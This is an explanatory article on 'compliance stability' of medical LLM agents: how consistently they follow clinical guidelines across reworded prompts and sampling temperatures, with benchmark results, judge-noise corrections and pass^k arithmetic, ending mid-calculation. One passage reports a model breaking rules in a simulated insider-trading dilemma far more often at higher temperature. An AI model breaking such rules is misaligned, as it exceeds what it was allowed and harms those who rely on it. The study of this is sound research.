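# Compliance stability of medical LLM agents: following clinical guidelines across prompt wording and sampling temperature

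## What compliance stability means

Compliance stability is the degree to which a medical AI agent keeps following a clinical guideline when someone rewords the request or runs the agent again. These agents use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to look up patient records, order tests and draft prescriptions. Their output can vary with the wording of a request and even between runs of the same request, so one correct decision is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

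Suppose a hospital patient's latest blood test shows a potassium level of 3.1 millimoles per litre (mmol/L). This is low, which can disturb the heart's rhythm. Under the hospital's protocol, staff should order replacement potassium and a repeat test when the level is below 3.5. A doctor types "Check this patient's potassium and follow the protocol", and the agent reads the record and places both orders. A colleague with the same patient types "Please look up the potassium for this patient and do what the protocol says." The agent reports a value of 3.1 and describes it as slightly low, but places neither order. The patient gets no potassium, and a colleague who doesn't know the protocol would think the agent had finished the task.

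The case is invented but realistic. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated hospital record system with 300 tasks that two physicians wrote. One type of task tells the agent to check a patient's potassium and order replacement potassium if the level is too low. The dose is 10 milliequivalents (the usual unit for potassium doses) for every 0.1 below the threshold, so a patient at 3.1 with a threshold of 3.5 should get 40 milliequivalents. On tasks from this collection, *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that small models sometimes placed an order and sometimes omitted it when given identical inputs.

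### The basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word. The model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

The prompt is all the text the model receives before it starts its answer. It includes the doctor's request and usually also standing instructions from the hospital and text the software has copied from the patient's record. The probability of each token depends on all the text before it, so rewording the prompt changes those probabilities, and one different token early in an answer can change the rest.

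Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely token, and at zero it always does, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, the same prompt can produce different text each time.

An LLM agent is a system in which the model chooses and carries out steps. Jiang and colleagues use pneumonia treatment to show how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot can answer a question about the standard hospital treatment, while an agent could work out a particular patient's risk scores, check allergies and drug interactions, look at earlier cultures, and queue the antibiotics for a physician to sign. Their test system gives the agent at most eight rounds per task. In each round, it requests data from the record, submits something to it, or declares the task finished. The potassium case needs about four rounds: read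 the value, order the replacement, order the repeat test, and finish. A run is one complete attempt at a task. In the invented case, the agent in the second doctor's run declared the task finished two steps early.

A clinical guideline is a published set of recommendations on what care to give in defined circumstances. *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), from the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, describes guidelines as statements with recommendations "intended to optimize patient care". The full definition, reproduced in the US government's eCQI Resource Center glossary entry *Clinical practice guidelines (CPG)*, also requires a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. A hospital protocol is usually narrower and more mechanical than a national guideline, but an agent can be judged against either because both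 set out for staff which decisions are acceptable for which patients.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "compliance stability" comes from *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a general survey of AI agents by Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026). They sort the evaluation of agents under five headings: cost, latency, accuracy, security and stability. They use "stability" to mean how much a system varies over repeated runs and how well it withstands small disturbances. In healthcare, which they single out under this heading, they want clinical decisions to match medical guidelines "regardless of prompt phrasing or stochastic sampling temperature". They give this requirement one sentence, without a formula or a threshold. They also want future benchmarks to report the standard deviation and the worst case alongside the average.

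Arunkumar and colleagues credit the idea to an earlier review. The title in their reference list matches *Evaluating large language models and agents in healthcare* (2025), by Chen, Xiang and colleagues, which covers 256 studies. That review appears not to use the phrase "compliance stability". It mentions the stability of medical models only in passing, noting that few evaluations assess bias, stability or cost-effectiveness. (It also calls for more checks on the stability of automatic graders, which is a different problem.) The requirement that decisions stay within guidelines across wordings and temperatures therefore seems to be Arunkumar and colleagues' own, or at least their own reading of a much vaguer complaint.

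Compliance stability has no standard definition, but researchers do measure its components, mostly one at a time and under other names. The closest formal vocabulary comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering. It uses "consistency" for how an agent behaves across identical reruns, "prompt robustness" for how it behaves when the prompt is reworded, and "compliance" for the share of tasks in which it breaks none of a list of constraints, such as not exposing personal data. The paper averages consistency and robustness into an overall reliability score but leaves compliance out, arguing that an average would hide rare and severe violations. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also separates rerunning a task from paraphrasing it.

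Compliance in this sense mostly means avoiding prohibited actions, whereas the potassium protocol requires the agent to act. An agent that reads a potassium level of 3.1 and stops has exposed no data and deleted no files, so it passes unless someone lists the protocol itself as a constraint.

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) uses "reasoning consistency" partly to mean whether advice about a particular patient stays the same across phrasings, and counts guideline violations separately, under safety. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) measures a related property, *adherence*, by cutting off a conversation at the point where a simulated clinician first applies a guideline and testing whether the model applies it too. It tests separately whether models can detect the guideline,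 and every model did better at detection than at adherence. An agent could thus recognise the potassium protocol and still leave out the order, which is a reason to judge agents by their actions rather than by what they can recite.

### A working definition

Fix a patient x, with all the facts in the record. Let G(x) be the permitted actions: all the decisions the guideline allows for that patient, including doing nothing where the guideline allows that. Let w be a wording of the request, d a decoding setting (chiefly the temperature), and A whatever the agent does in one run. Then

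p(x, w, d) = Pr( A ∈ G(x) | x, w, d )

is the probability that a run ends in a permitted action. An agent has high compliance stability for patient x if this probability is high for every reasonable wording and setting, and varies little between them.

In the potassium case, every decision in G(x) contains both orders, so replacement without a repeat test is not in G(x). For a patient at 3.8, G(x) is different, and the right decision is to place no order. The definition therefore holds the facts fixed while the wording changes. A rewording that turns 3.1 into 3.8, or drops the instruction to follow the protocol, is no longer a paraphrase, and the agent should respond differently. The choice of test patients also matters, because an agent that orders potassium for everybody would be perfectly stable on patients at 3.1, but its order would be dangerous for a patient at 5.6.

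Compliance stability distinguishes agents that have the same average compliance. Suppose one agent complies in 98% of runs under the first doctor's wording and 60% under the second's, while another complies in 79% of runs under both. A test that pools the two wordings would give both agents an average of 79%, but they need different fixes. The first agent is sensitive to phrasing, so a hospital could fix much of the problem by giving doctors a standard wording. That wouldn't help the second agent, which is equally unreliable under both wordings.

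Compliance stability means that p, the probability that the agent follows the guideline, is high and varies little across prompt wordings and temperature settings. The definition needs no separate term for repeated runs, because p already covers them. If p is 60%, the agent departs from the guideline in about four out of ten runs with the same prompt and settings. A high p matters more than a small spread. If p is close to 1 for every wording and setting, the spread must be small, but an agent that complies in only 5% of runs under every wording also has a small spread. The value of p under the worst wording is therefore the main measure of stability, and the spread mainly helps to locate the cause of noncompliance.

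The probability also has to be measured for each patient before it is averaged, because an average can stay the same while individual answers change. D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, gave small medical models 91 multiple-choice questions on children's hormone disorders, at temperature zero, under two prompts that differed only slightly in syntax. The best model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, got 35% right with each prompt but chose the same option under both on only 64% of the questions. Some answers went from right to wrong, some from wrong to right, and some from one wrong option to another. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization* (2026) similarly reports that, on two clinical text tasks, higher accuracy did not guarantee that a model's answers would stay the same when the prompt was paraphrased.

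Which wordings and settings are "reasonable" remains a judgement. Taken literally, Arunkumar and colleagues ask for compliance at any sampling temperature, which seems more than a hospital needs if it can lock the temperature and test the agent at that setting. Wording is probably the harder problem for most buyers, because a hospital cannot control how its doctors write. But temperature becomes a concern again if a supplier changes the decoding settings in an update.

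### Compliant and consistent

An agent is consistent if it makes the same decision each time, whether or not the guideline permits that decision. Compliance stability instead requires the agent to follow the guideline across prompt wordings and sampling temperatures. Suppose the protocol lets the prescriber choose between tablets and liquid potassium. The potassium case then has four possible outcomes.

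| | Same decision every time | Decision varies |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted every time** | Tablets and a repeat test on every run. Stable. | Tablets on some runs, liquid on others, always with a repeat test. Also stable. |
| **Not permitted every time** | No order on any run. Consistent, but not stable in the required sense. | Both orders on some runs, none on others. Not stable. |

The lower left cell is easy to misread because agreement between runs looks like reliability. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, score outcome consistency so that an agent that fails a task on every run does as well as one that succeeds on every run. They do this deliberately to keep consistency separate from accuracy, which is sensible as long as nobody takes the score as a sign that the agent is right.

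Some models consistently give the same wrong answer. D'Amario and colleagues ran each question ten times at several temperatures and counted the questions on which a model picked the same option every time. At a temperature of 0.3, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B gave the same right answer all ten times on 14 questions and the same wrong answer all ten times on 11. Diabetica-7B, another medical model, was consistently right on 13 questions and consistently wrong on 16. Raising the temperature to 1.0 made answers much less consistent, but Diabetica-7B was still consistently wrong on 7 questions and consistently right on only 3.

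Agreement across wordings is also a poor guide to whether a model's answers are correct. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Large Language Models*, tested five small models on 600 exam and research questions, each asked in five prompt styles. Gemma 2 was the most consistent. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, it gave the same answer in all five styles 63.5% of the time, against 35% for Llama 3.2. But its most frequent answer was correct on only 40% of those questions, against 49% for Llama 3.2, and it was the least accurate of the four instruction-tuned models on all three question sets. Hariprasad calls such models "reliably incorrect". Both studies used questions with a single right option and models of at most eight billion parameters, far behind the best current ones, so the rates will not carry over to a modern hospital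 agent, but the distinction between consistency and correctness does not depend on them.

Compliance stability affects how doctors should check an agent's work. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, has described research in which models changed their medical recommendations on identical prompts, and advised clinicians to ask again or try more than one model. Asking again takes little effort and will often expose an agent whose answers vary, but doctors can catch an agent that leaves out the potassium every time only by comparing its work with the protocol.

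Rabanser and colleagues argue that predictable failures are better than unpredictable ones, even when the unpredictable ones are rare. This is surely right for engineers, because one test case exposes the missing order and the same case can confirm the repair. But until someone runs that test, every patient with low potassium goes without an order. Consistent errors are therefore easier to find, but they do not count toward an agent's compliance stability.

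The opposite mistake occurs in the upper right cell, where any measure that compares one run with another will count tablets on Monday and liquid on Tuesday as instability, although the protocol allows both. The Institute of Medicine states that guidelines should not dictate a one-size-fits-all approach, and many recommendations leave room for a choice of drug, dose form or timing. Requiring the same choice every time holds the agent to a stricter rule than the guideline sets for doctors. A hospital might still want uniform orders because they are easier to audit and simpler for the pharmacy, but it should then state that it requires consistency as well as compliance. The permitted choices also depend on the patient, so if the record shows that the patient cannot swallow tablets, tablets are no longer in G(x), and a run that orders them is a violation, however little it differs from the previous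 run.

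## Turning a clinical guideline into a test

Compliance stability depends on the set of permitted actions, G(x), which nobody has written down for most guidelines. Guideline panels write prose for clinicians, who fill the gaps from their training. A test needs this set to be fixed for every patient before the agent runs. Otherwise, the score may change because someone interpreted the guideline differently, even though the agent did the same thing as before.

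### From the potassium protocol to permitted actions

The first step is to choose a specific version of a document. The potassium case uses the hospital's own protocol, identified by its date, because the hospital expects its staff to follow it. A national guideline might set a different threshold.

Next, the test's author splits the text into conditions and actions. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) lists *Arden Syntax* and *PROforma* among the early frameworks for this. Both let computers run clinical rules on structured data decades ago. Language models now do much of the extraction. In *MedGuideX* (2026), a model extracts the patient population, condition, recommended action, any exceptions and grade of evidence, then builds a decision tree from them. Another model call checks that every branch ends in an output, and software compiles the tree into a short program.

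The potassium protocol has one condition, a result below 3.5, and two actions: giving the replacement dose in milliequivalents (mEq) and repeating the test. It lists no exceptions. This is a gap because patients with failing kidneys clear potassium poorly, so the standard dose could be dangerous for them.

The author then writes cases that specify every condition. A record that says only "low potassium" is too vague. It needs the potassium value, the time of the sample, any doses given since, kidney function, and whether the patient can swallow tablets. Some cases should have values at the threshold, and some should call for no order.

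| Patient's record | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| 3.1, nothing unusual | 40 mEq as tablets or liquid, and a repeat test |
| 3.1, cannot swallow tablets | 40 mEq as liquid, and a repeat test |
| 3.4, nothing unusual | 10 mEq as tablets or liquid, and a repeat test |
| 3.5, nothing unusual | No order |
| 5.6, nothing unusual | No potassium; alerting a doctor is allowed |
| No potassium result | Order a test or report the gap; no replacement yet |
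| 3.1, severe kidney failure | Not covered by the protocol; clinicians must decide |

Finally, clinicians should check the list separately and before seeing any agent's output, so that it cannot sway them. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) turned English cancer guidelines into if-then rules, and three clinicians independently judged whether each rule had the right conditions and recommendation. This check matters most for the last row of the table. If the clinicians cannot agree on the patient with kidney failure, the author can permit both answers or drop the case, but should not pick one without saying so.

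### What the large guideline tests measure

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied much the same procedure to cancer care in *MedGUIDE*. They started from 55 decision trees for 17 cancers, published by the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a US alliance of cancer centres. GPT-4o listed every path from the top of a tree to an endpoint, people reviewed the paths, and 14 models wrote patient descriptions to fit them. Each question asks for the next step in a patient's care and offers all the endpoints of the tree as options. Only the endpoint of the patient's own path counts as correct.

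Filtering for quality cut 16,000 questions to 7,747. The team ran 25 models on them at temperature zero. GPT-4.1 did best with 64.4%, and Meditron-7b, a medical model, did worst with 17.0%. None of the five medical models reached 47%. Most of the models the team retested did better when the prompt included the decision tree.

Weaknesses in the questions limit how much these scores can be trusted. The team left out trees with loops or ambiguous endpoints, which clinicians would probably also find hardest. The paper credits "six medical experts" with rating a sample of 500 questions, but its appendix lists one third-year medical student and five people from biology, genetics and epidemiology programmes. A model trained on their ratings then graded the other 15,500. In one printed example, the patient description already states that the plan is consolidation treatment with arsenic trioxide,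 which is the correct answer.

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* presents CPGBench, which uses free-form replies instead of answer options. It covers 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. For each recommendation, a model wrote a conversation in which a simulated clinician applies it. In the detection task, the tested model has to find the recommendation in the full conversation. In the adherence task, the conversation stops just before the recommendation, and the tested model writes the next reply with no hint that guidelines are the subject. A judge model then decides whether the reply contains the recommendation.

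The eight models detected between 71% and 90% of recommendations but applied only 22% to 63%. GPT-5 and Llama3-8B detected almost the same share, about 79%, yet GPT-5 applied 63% and Llama3-8B 22%. The benchmark includes 6,632 recommendations where an omission, delay or mistake could cause severe harm within hours or days. Every model detected a larger share of these than of the full set but applied a smaller share.

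The paper calls this a "know-do" gap, which is only partly fair. Detection is closer to reading comprehension than to knowledge, because the recommendation is already on the page. A model can spot a sentence about repeat testing without being able to identify when a patient needs a repeat test. The adherence task requires one particular recommendation in one particular reply, so a model that first asks the patient a sensible question may score zero. The gap between knowledge and action is therefore probably smaller than the figures suggest. But the contrast between GPT-5 and Llama3-8B shows that a hospital can learn very little from a good detection score about whether a model will act on a guideline.

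*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives cleaner evidence of the gap because it compares a model's reasoning with its decision in the same answer. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision left it out, much like the agent that reports a potassium of 3.1 as low and then places no order. This gap is much smaller than the one CPGBench found.

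The benchmark has 1,586 items from NCCN guidelines as they stood in March 2026 and 419 from published case reports of colorectal cancer. Nine models answered at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the most guideline items right, 37.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the fewest, 15.8%. On 42.1% of all items, no model was right. The models did worst on items where the patient had to move to a different section of the same guideline, and the best model got 14% of these right. All nine models date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

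In 348 of the items, as in the "no potassium result" row of the table, the record lacks a fact that the decision depends on, and the correct answer is to ask for it. These items test whether an agent acts too soon. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview committed to an action prematurely in about 21% of guideline items, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven models.

The benchmark is less clear about its most common type of item, the 920 in which the guideline lists two or more treatments. The paper first describes the task as selecting the treatment that suits the patient, but later counts all 920 among the items where the model should request more information before acting. An agent that picks a suitable treatment without asking first would comply under the first description and fail under the second.

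### Firm and weak recommendations

Many recommendations are not simple instructions, and a judge model can miss this. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) tested 35 models on all 142 recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force. This panel grades preventive services A or B if it recommends them, D if it advises against them, C if the choice depends on professional judgement and the patient's preferences, and I if the evidence is insufficient.

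GPT-4o wrote a question from an imaginary patient for each recommendation, and GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each model's answer matched the Task Force. The judge rated every answer twice, and the main analysis kept only answers on which the two ratings agreed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89 in the 2025 round and 0.94 in the 2026 round. No human checked the ratings, so these figures only measure how consistent the judge was, and its ratings could still be wrong.

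In 2026, match rates ran from 50.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 87.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Models matched grade C recommendations most often, at 95%, and grade I least often, at 41%. Johnson and Gaissmaier attribute the high figure to models hedging about nearly everything, which happens to be right for grade C. When the judge sorted the 2026 answers into four categories instead of two, it classed 85% as equivocating or sending the user elsewhere for more information, so the same answer could count as a match on one scale and a hedge on the other.

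The choice of scale also affects what counts as instability. The original prompts said that the user wanted only non-binding, hypothetical advice. Removing that statement cut the share of equivocal answers from 85% to 51% but had little effect on the match rate. A tester would therefore see a large change on the four-way scale but little change on the two-way scale. For an agent that places orders, the judge should answer a narrower question, such as whether the agent ordered the screening test, declined to, or left the choice to the patient.

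Models can also make the opposite mistake and turn a suggestion into an instruction. Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, wrote one case for each of 59 statements in four European guidelines on colorectal endoscopy. Three specialists judged the content of GPT-5's answers separately from the wording. The content matched the guideline in 54 cases. The wording matched the recommendation's strength in 38 of the 44 strong recommendations, but in only 5 of the 15 weak ones. Typically, GPT-5 wrote "should" or "must" where the panel had deliberately left room for judgement. When the prompt asked GPT-5 to consider the strength of the recommendation and the evidence, the wording was right in 56 of the 59 cases. The study is small, with one run per case, but the difference between strong and weak recommendations is large.

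A test writer can make the same mistake. If a guideline suggests considering a treatment and the writer records "if this condition, give the treatment", G(x) contains only that action, and the test marks an agent wrong for reasonably declining. One of MedGUIDE's reference answers is "Consider WLI" (whole-lung irradiation), and the benchmark counts every other option as an error. Recording the strength of each recommendation during extraction, as MedGuideX does with evidence grades, makes the mistake easier to catch.

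### Scoring when the reference is uncertain

Guidelines often conflict. The US Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40, while England's screening programme invites women every three years from about 50. A test case should name the guideline that applies, or at least the country and the hospital. If the hospital has not chosen between two guidelines, the fairest rule is to accept any complete plan that either one allows, unless clinicians judge it unsafe for that patient. The plan must be complete because an agent could otherwise combine the starting age from one guideline with the interval from the other, which gives a schedule that neither supports. An agent that switches between the two complete plans is compliant but inconsistent.

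Guideline updates are easier to handle. Each case should carry a date and be scored against the edition in force on that date. An answer that fits only the previous edition is noncompliant, but it should have its own label because giving the agent the current guideline may be enough to fix it. Only recommendations that have changed can show whether an agent is up to date. CPGBench reports that GPT-4o followed advice published after the model's release, in some cases because the new edition repeated the old one, as with yearly flu vaccination. A new edition changes which actions are permitted, so testers should rescore old runs before comparing them with new ones. Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark so that software can regenerate the items from a new NCCN edition.

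When a recommendation depends on the patient's preference, the permitted actions depend on what the record contains. If the patient has declined a screening test, ordering it is a violation. If the record contains no preference, the agent may set out the options, ask, or leave the decision to the clinician, but it may not place the order. The test should include both these cases and firm recommendations, because an agent that always hedges would do well on preference cases alone.

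Justified departures from a guideline are the hardest to score. Clinicians sometimes depart from a guideline for good reasons, and an agent that never did so would be worse for some patients. Zhang and colleagues approached this with their 419 case reports, using the treatment the physician gave as the reference answer. In 66.4% of the cases, no model matched that treatment. GLM-5 ranked third on the guideline items but ninth on the case reports, so following guidelines and matching physicians' decisions seem to be different skills.

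The paper interprets success on the case reports as a sign that a model can depart from guidelines as an expert would. This goes too far because journals favour unusual cases, and one physician's choice may not be the only good one, or even a good one. The paper does caution that a wrong answer here means only that the model failed to reproduce a particular decision. Case reports are useful for finding situations where departures arise, but clinicians still have to decide which actions to permit.

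It is best to decide before the test how to handle foreseeable cases that call for departing from the guideline. For example, the clinicians might decide that the patient with kidney failure and a potassium of 3.1 should get no potassium until a doctor has reviewed the case. They would then add withholding potassium and calling the doctor to G(x) as a single response, and remove the standard dose, even though the protocol as written calls for it.

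The test's author will still fail to anticipate some departures from the guideline. The author should score these as noncompliant at first, then send them to clinicians, who judge each action against the patient's record without knowing which wording or run produced it. If the clinicians accept an action, the author adds it to G(x) for that patient and rescores every run. Without rescoring, the same action would pass in the reviewed run and fail in the others, and the agent would look unstable when only the scoring differed. The author should report compliance both before and after review to show how much it depends on the clinicians' leniency.

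An agent's explanation should count in its favor only if the patient record supports it. In one MedGUIDE case, a 16-year-old's lung metastases had disappeared completely after treatment, and the guideline's next step was to consider whole-lung irradiation. GPT-4.1 chose continued chemotherapy with palliative surgery. It fluently justified this choice by citing the toxicity of irradiation, but Li and colleagues point out that it overlooked the complete response in the lungs. A judge that rewarded good reasoning might well have accepted this as a justified departure from the guideline.

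### Separating the judge's changes from the agent's

A program can check the drug, dose and repeat test in a potassium order, but free-text advice is harder to check. Zhang and colleagues used a rule-based program to do it, and two oncologists agreed with 93.1% of the verdicts they reviewed. The program always gives the same verdict on the same text. But it matches next steps partly by counting shared words, so two answers that describe the same plan differently could get different scores.

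Most testers use a model as judge instead, and a judge's verdict can depend on the wording of its instructions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a Claude Haiku judge that changed its verdict on an agent's behaviour from unsafe to safe when the policy's "must not" became "is prohibited from". If a tester measures an agent's stability with such a judge, some of the measured instability will come from the judge.

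Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured the effect of rewording with 25 judge models and 880 items, such as factual statements to check and summaries to rate. Each judge rated an item twice under the same instruction and once under a reworded one. Disagreement between the identical prompts shows how noisy the judge is, and any additional disagreement across wordings is due to the rewording. When Claude Haiku rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, for example, it agreed with itself 99.8% of the time on identical prompts but only 79.2% across wordings.

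Averaged over the judges, rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points on these 1-to-5 ratings and by 5.7 points on yes/no questions about facts. The drop was smaller still when judges chose between two texts. This suggests asking a medical judge the yes/no question of whether an action is on the list of permitted actions, rather than asking it to rate adherence from 1 to 5. A small drop can be misleading when a judge is very noisy, because its agreement is already low before any rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore excluded results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

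Forcing a yes or no also causes problems when the answer is borderline. Human raters in the CPGBench study gave half marks to about 44% of the adherence replies they checked. The judge could not give half marks, and it failed 57% of those half-mark replies and passed 43%. The paper's kappa of 0.70 between judge and humans excludes these replies. In a stability test, a slight change in a borderline reply could flip the score even though the agent's advice was practically the same.

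To separate changes in the agent from changes in the judge, the tester should store all of the agent's outputs and have the judge rate them again. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) did this with 300 stored conversations and a modified judge prompt. Of the 299 conversations with valid results, 275 kept the same verdict. The other 24 changes came from the judge, since the conversations were identical.

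The repeat ratings also allow a rough correction. Suppose an agent handles 100 patients under two wordings, and the judge's verdict differs between the wordings for 12 of them. When the judge rates the same stored outputs a second time, with the same instructions, 5% of its verdicts change. Let d be the share of patients for whom the agent's compliance really changed. If the judge's slips are random and equally likely in either direction, then

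0.12 = d × 0.95 + (1 − d) × 0.05

The first term covers real changes that the judge's errors do not hide, and the second covers false changes that those errors create. Solving for d gives 0.07 / 0.90, or about 8%, so the judge caused roughly a third of the apparent instability.

Real slips are concentrated in some cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority for that pair. The rate was 4% to 6% for the typical pair, but 56% for the worst. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, which makes this a harsh test, but borderline medical answers are hard to judge for the same reason. A majority vote over several ratings helps, although it took about 11 ratings to recover the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. Clinicians should also read the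 cases where the verdict changed, which are usually few enough to check by hand.

The judge's instructions should stay the same while the agent's prompt varies, and the judge should receive only the patient's record, the permitted actions and what the agent did. If its prompt also includes the doctor's request, every rewording of that request changes the judge's prompt too, and rating the stored outputs again under a single wording will not reveal this. The tester can repeat the whole comparison with a second version of the judge's instructions. If the agent still complies less often under one doctor's wording than under the other's, the difference probably comes from the agent.

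## How stability is measured

A crossed test measures stability by running the agent on every patient under every wording, several times each. Each run scores 1 if the decision is among the permitted actions and 0 otherwise. Repeated runs with the same patient and wording show how much the agent varies when nothing changes, and comparing the wordings shows how much the phrasing adds. One run per patient cannot show whether an agent is stable, because the tester can't tell whether the wording caused a failure or the agent would sometimes have failed anyway.

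The test should use the settings that the hospital will use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* argues that evidence covers only the exact configuration tested, so a change of model, standing prompt or tools means retesting whatever it affects. Temperature alone can greatly change how often a model breaks the rules. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put seven models in a simulated insider-trading dilemma, with 300 runs at each temperature. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature zero and 53.3% at 0.6, while three other models never did at any temperature.

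Models can write and check the paraphrases. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase benchmark questions, dropped paraphrases that shared more than 80% of their words with the original, and kept those that other models judged equivalent. Human annotators agreed with this filter on 97% to 98% of the pairs they checked. For a medical test, a clinician should also check the wordings, because "consider the protocol" closely resembles "follow the protocol" but is a weaker instruction. The wordings should also be like what staff type. Rabanser and colleagues used paraphrases with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

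### Twenty runs on one patient

Take the patient with a potassium of 3.1 again, who needs both replacement potassium and a repeat test. Suppose four colleagues word the request differently and the agent runs five times on each wording, with these invented results:

| Wording | Compliant runs | Compliance | Pairs of runs that disagree | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Check this patient's potassium and follow the protocol" | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0 of 10 | 1.00 |
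| B: "Follow the potassium protocol for this patient" | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0 of 10 | 1.00 |
| C: "Can you check the potassium and do what the protocol says?" | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 4 of 10 | 0.40 |
| D: "Please look up the potassium for this patient and do what the protocol says" | 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 6 of 10 | 0.00 |

The agent complied in 16 of 20 runs, so its mean compliance is 0.80. Its compliance under the worst wording, the main measure of stability, is only 0.40.

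Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs of runs on the same case that end in different decisions. Decisions are classed only as compliant or noncompliant, so tablets on one run and liquid on the next count as agreement. Comparing drug, dose and timing requires order-level measures. If c of n runs comply, c × (n − c) of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs disagree. Wording C has 4 × 1 = 4 disagreeing pairs and wording D has 2 × 3 = 6. Across the four wordings, 10 of 40 pairs disagree, so the disagreement within wordings is 0.25.

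Across all 20 runs, 16 × 4 = 64 of the 190 pairs disagree, a rate of 0.34. This is higher than the rate for pairs with the same wording (10 of 40, or 0.25) because the other 150 pairs compare runs with different wordings, and 54 of those disagree (0.36).

The measure pass^k is the probability that all of k runs on a case succeed. The estimate from n runs, of which c comply, is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

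where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For wording C, 4 of the 10 possible sets of three runs contain no failure, so pass^3 is 0.40. Wording D has only two compliant runs, so every set of three contains a failure. The average over the four wordings is (1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0) / 4 = 0.60. Pooled, the estimate is C(16, 3) / C(20, 3) = 560 / 1,140 = 0.49.

Cubing the compliance rate is simpler but gives too high a result on average, because it can count the same run more than once. For wording D, it gives 0.06, even though fewer than three of the five runs succeeded.

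The 0.60 figure applies to a doctor who makes the same request three times in the same words. The 0.49 figure is closer to the case of three doctors who each word the request in their own way, because one bad wording can make the set of three fail. If no two of the doctors use the same wording, the figure drops to 0.46. The pooled figure is more relevant to a hospital with many staff.

Faghih and colleagues found the same difference in real models. In one experiment, four models answered 402 questions under seven wordings, with five samples per wording at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. For example, on questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness in 6.6% of same-wording pairs and 17.2% of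 different-wording pairs. In the one exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so correctness could vary little. Using five different wordings for five attempts, instead of repeating one wording, lowered the chance that all five were correct by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points.

It also *raised* the chance that at least one attempt succeeded, by 1.1 to 9.7 points. Developers often report this chance as pass@k, a name easily confused with pass^k. In the potassium case, pass@3 is 0.98 within wordings and above 0.99 pooled, which makes the agent look excellent. Faghih and colleagues recommend pass@k where someone can easily spot a failure and retry, and pass^k, which requires every attempt to succeed, where failures may go unnoticed. A missing potassium order is easy to overlook, so pass^k is the right choice here.

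The choice of measure can determine which model a hospital buys. Among 118 pairs of models whose average success across wordings differed by at most two points, the two measures gave opposite rankings for 53% of the pairs.

### Separating wording from chance

The variance of a score that is either 0 or 1 is p(1 − p), where p is the share of ones. Across all 20 runs, p is 0.8, so the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which splits exactly into two parts.

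The part between wordings is the average squared distance of the four compliance rates from their mean:

(0.2² + 0.2² + 0² + 0.4²) / 4 = 0.06

The part within wordings is the average of each wording's own variance:

(0 + 0 + 0.16 + 0.24) / 4 = 0.10

On these raw figures, wording accounts for 0.06 / 0.16, or 38%, of the variation, and run-to-run sampling for the rest.

The wording share is too high, however, because the tester estimates each compliance rate from only five runs. Suppose the agent complied 80% of the time under every wording. By chance, some wordings would still show five successes and others three, and the observed rates would have a variance of about 0.16 / 5 = 0.032. The error is greatest with one run per wording, because every observed rate is then 0 or 1, the variance within wordings comes out as zero, and the calculation attributes all the variance to wording. *Within-Model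 vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that most prompting studies risk this error by taking one sample per prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how far models depend on phrasing, presents its own prompt share only as an upper bound.

Libert and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the variance that luck alone would produce. Their calculation starts from the sample variance of the rates, which divides by one less than the number of wordings:

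(0.2² + 0.2² + 0² + 0.4²) / 3 = 0.08

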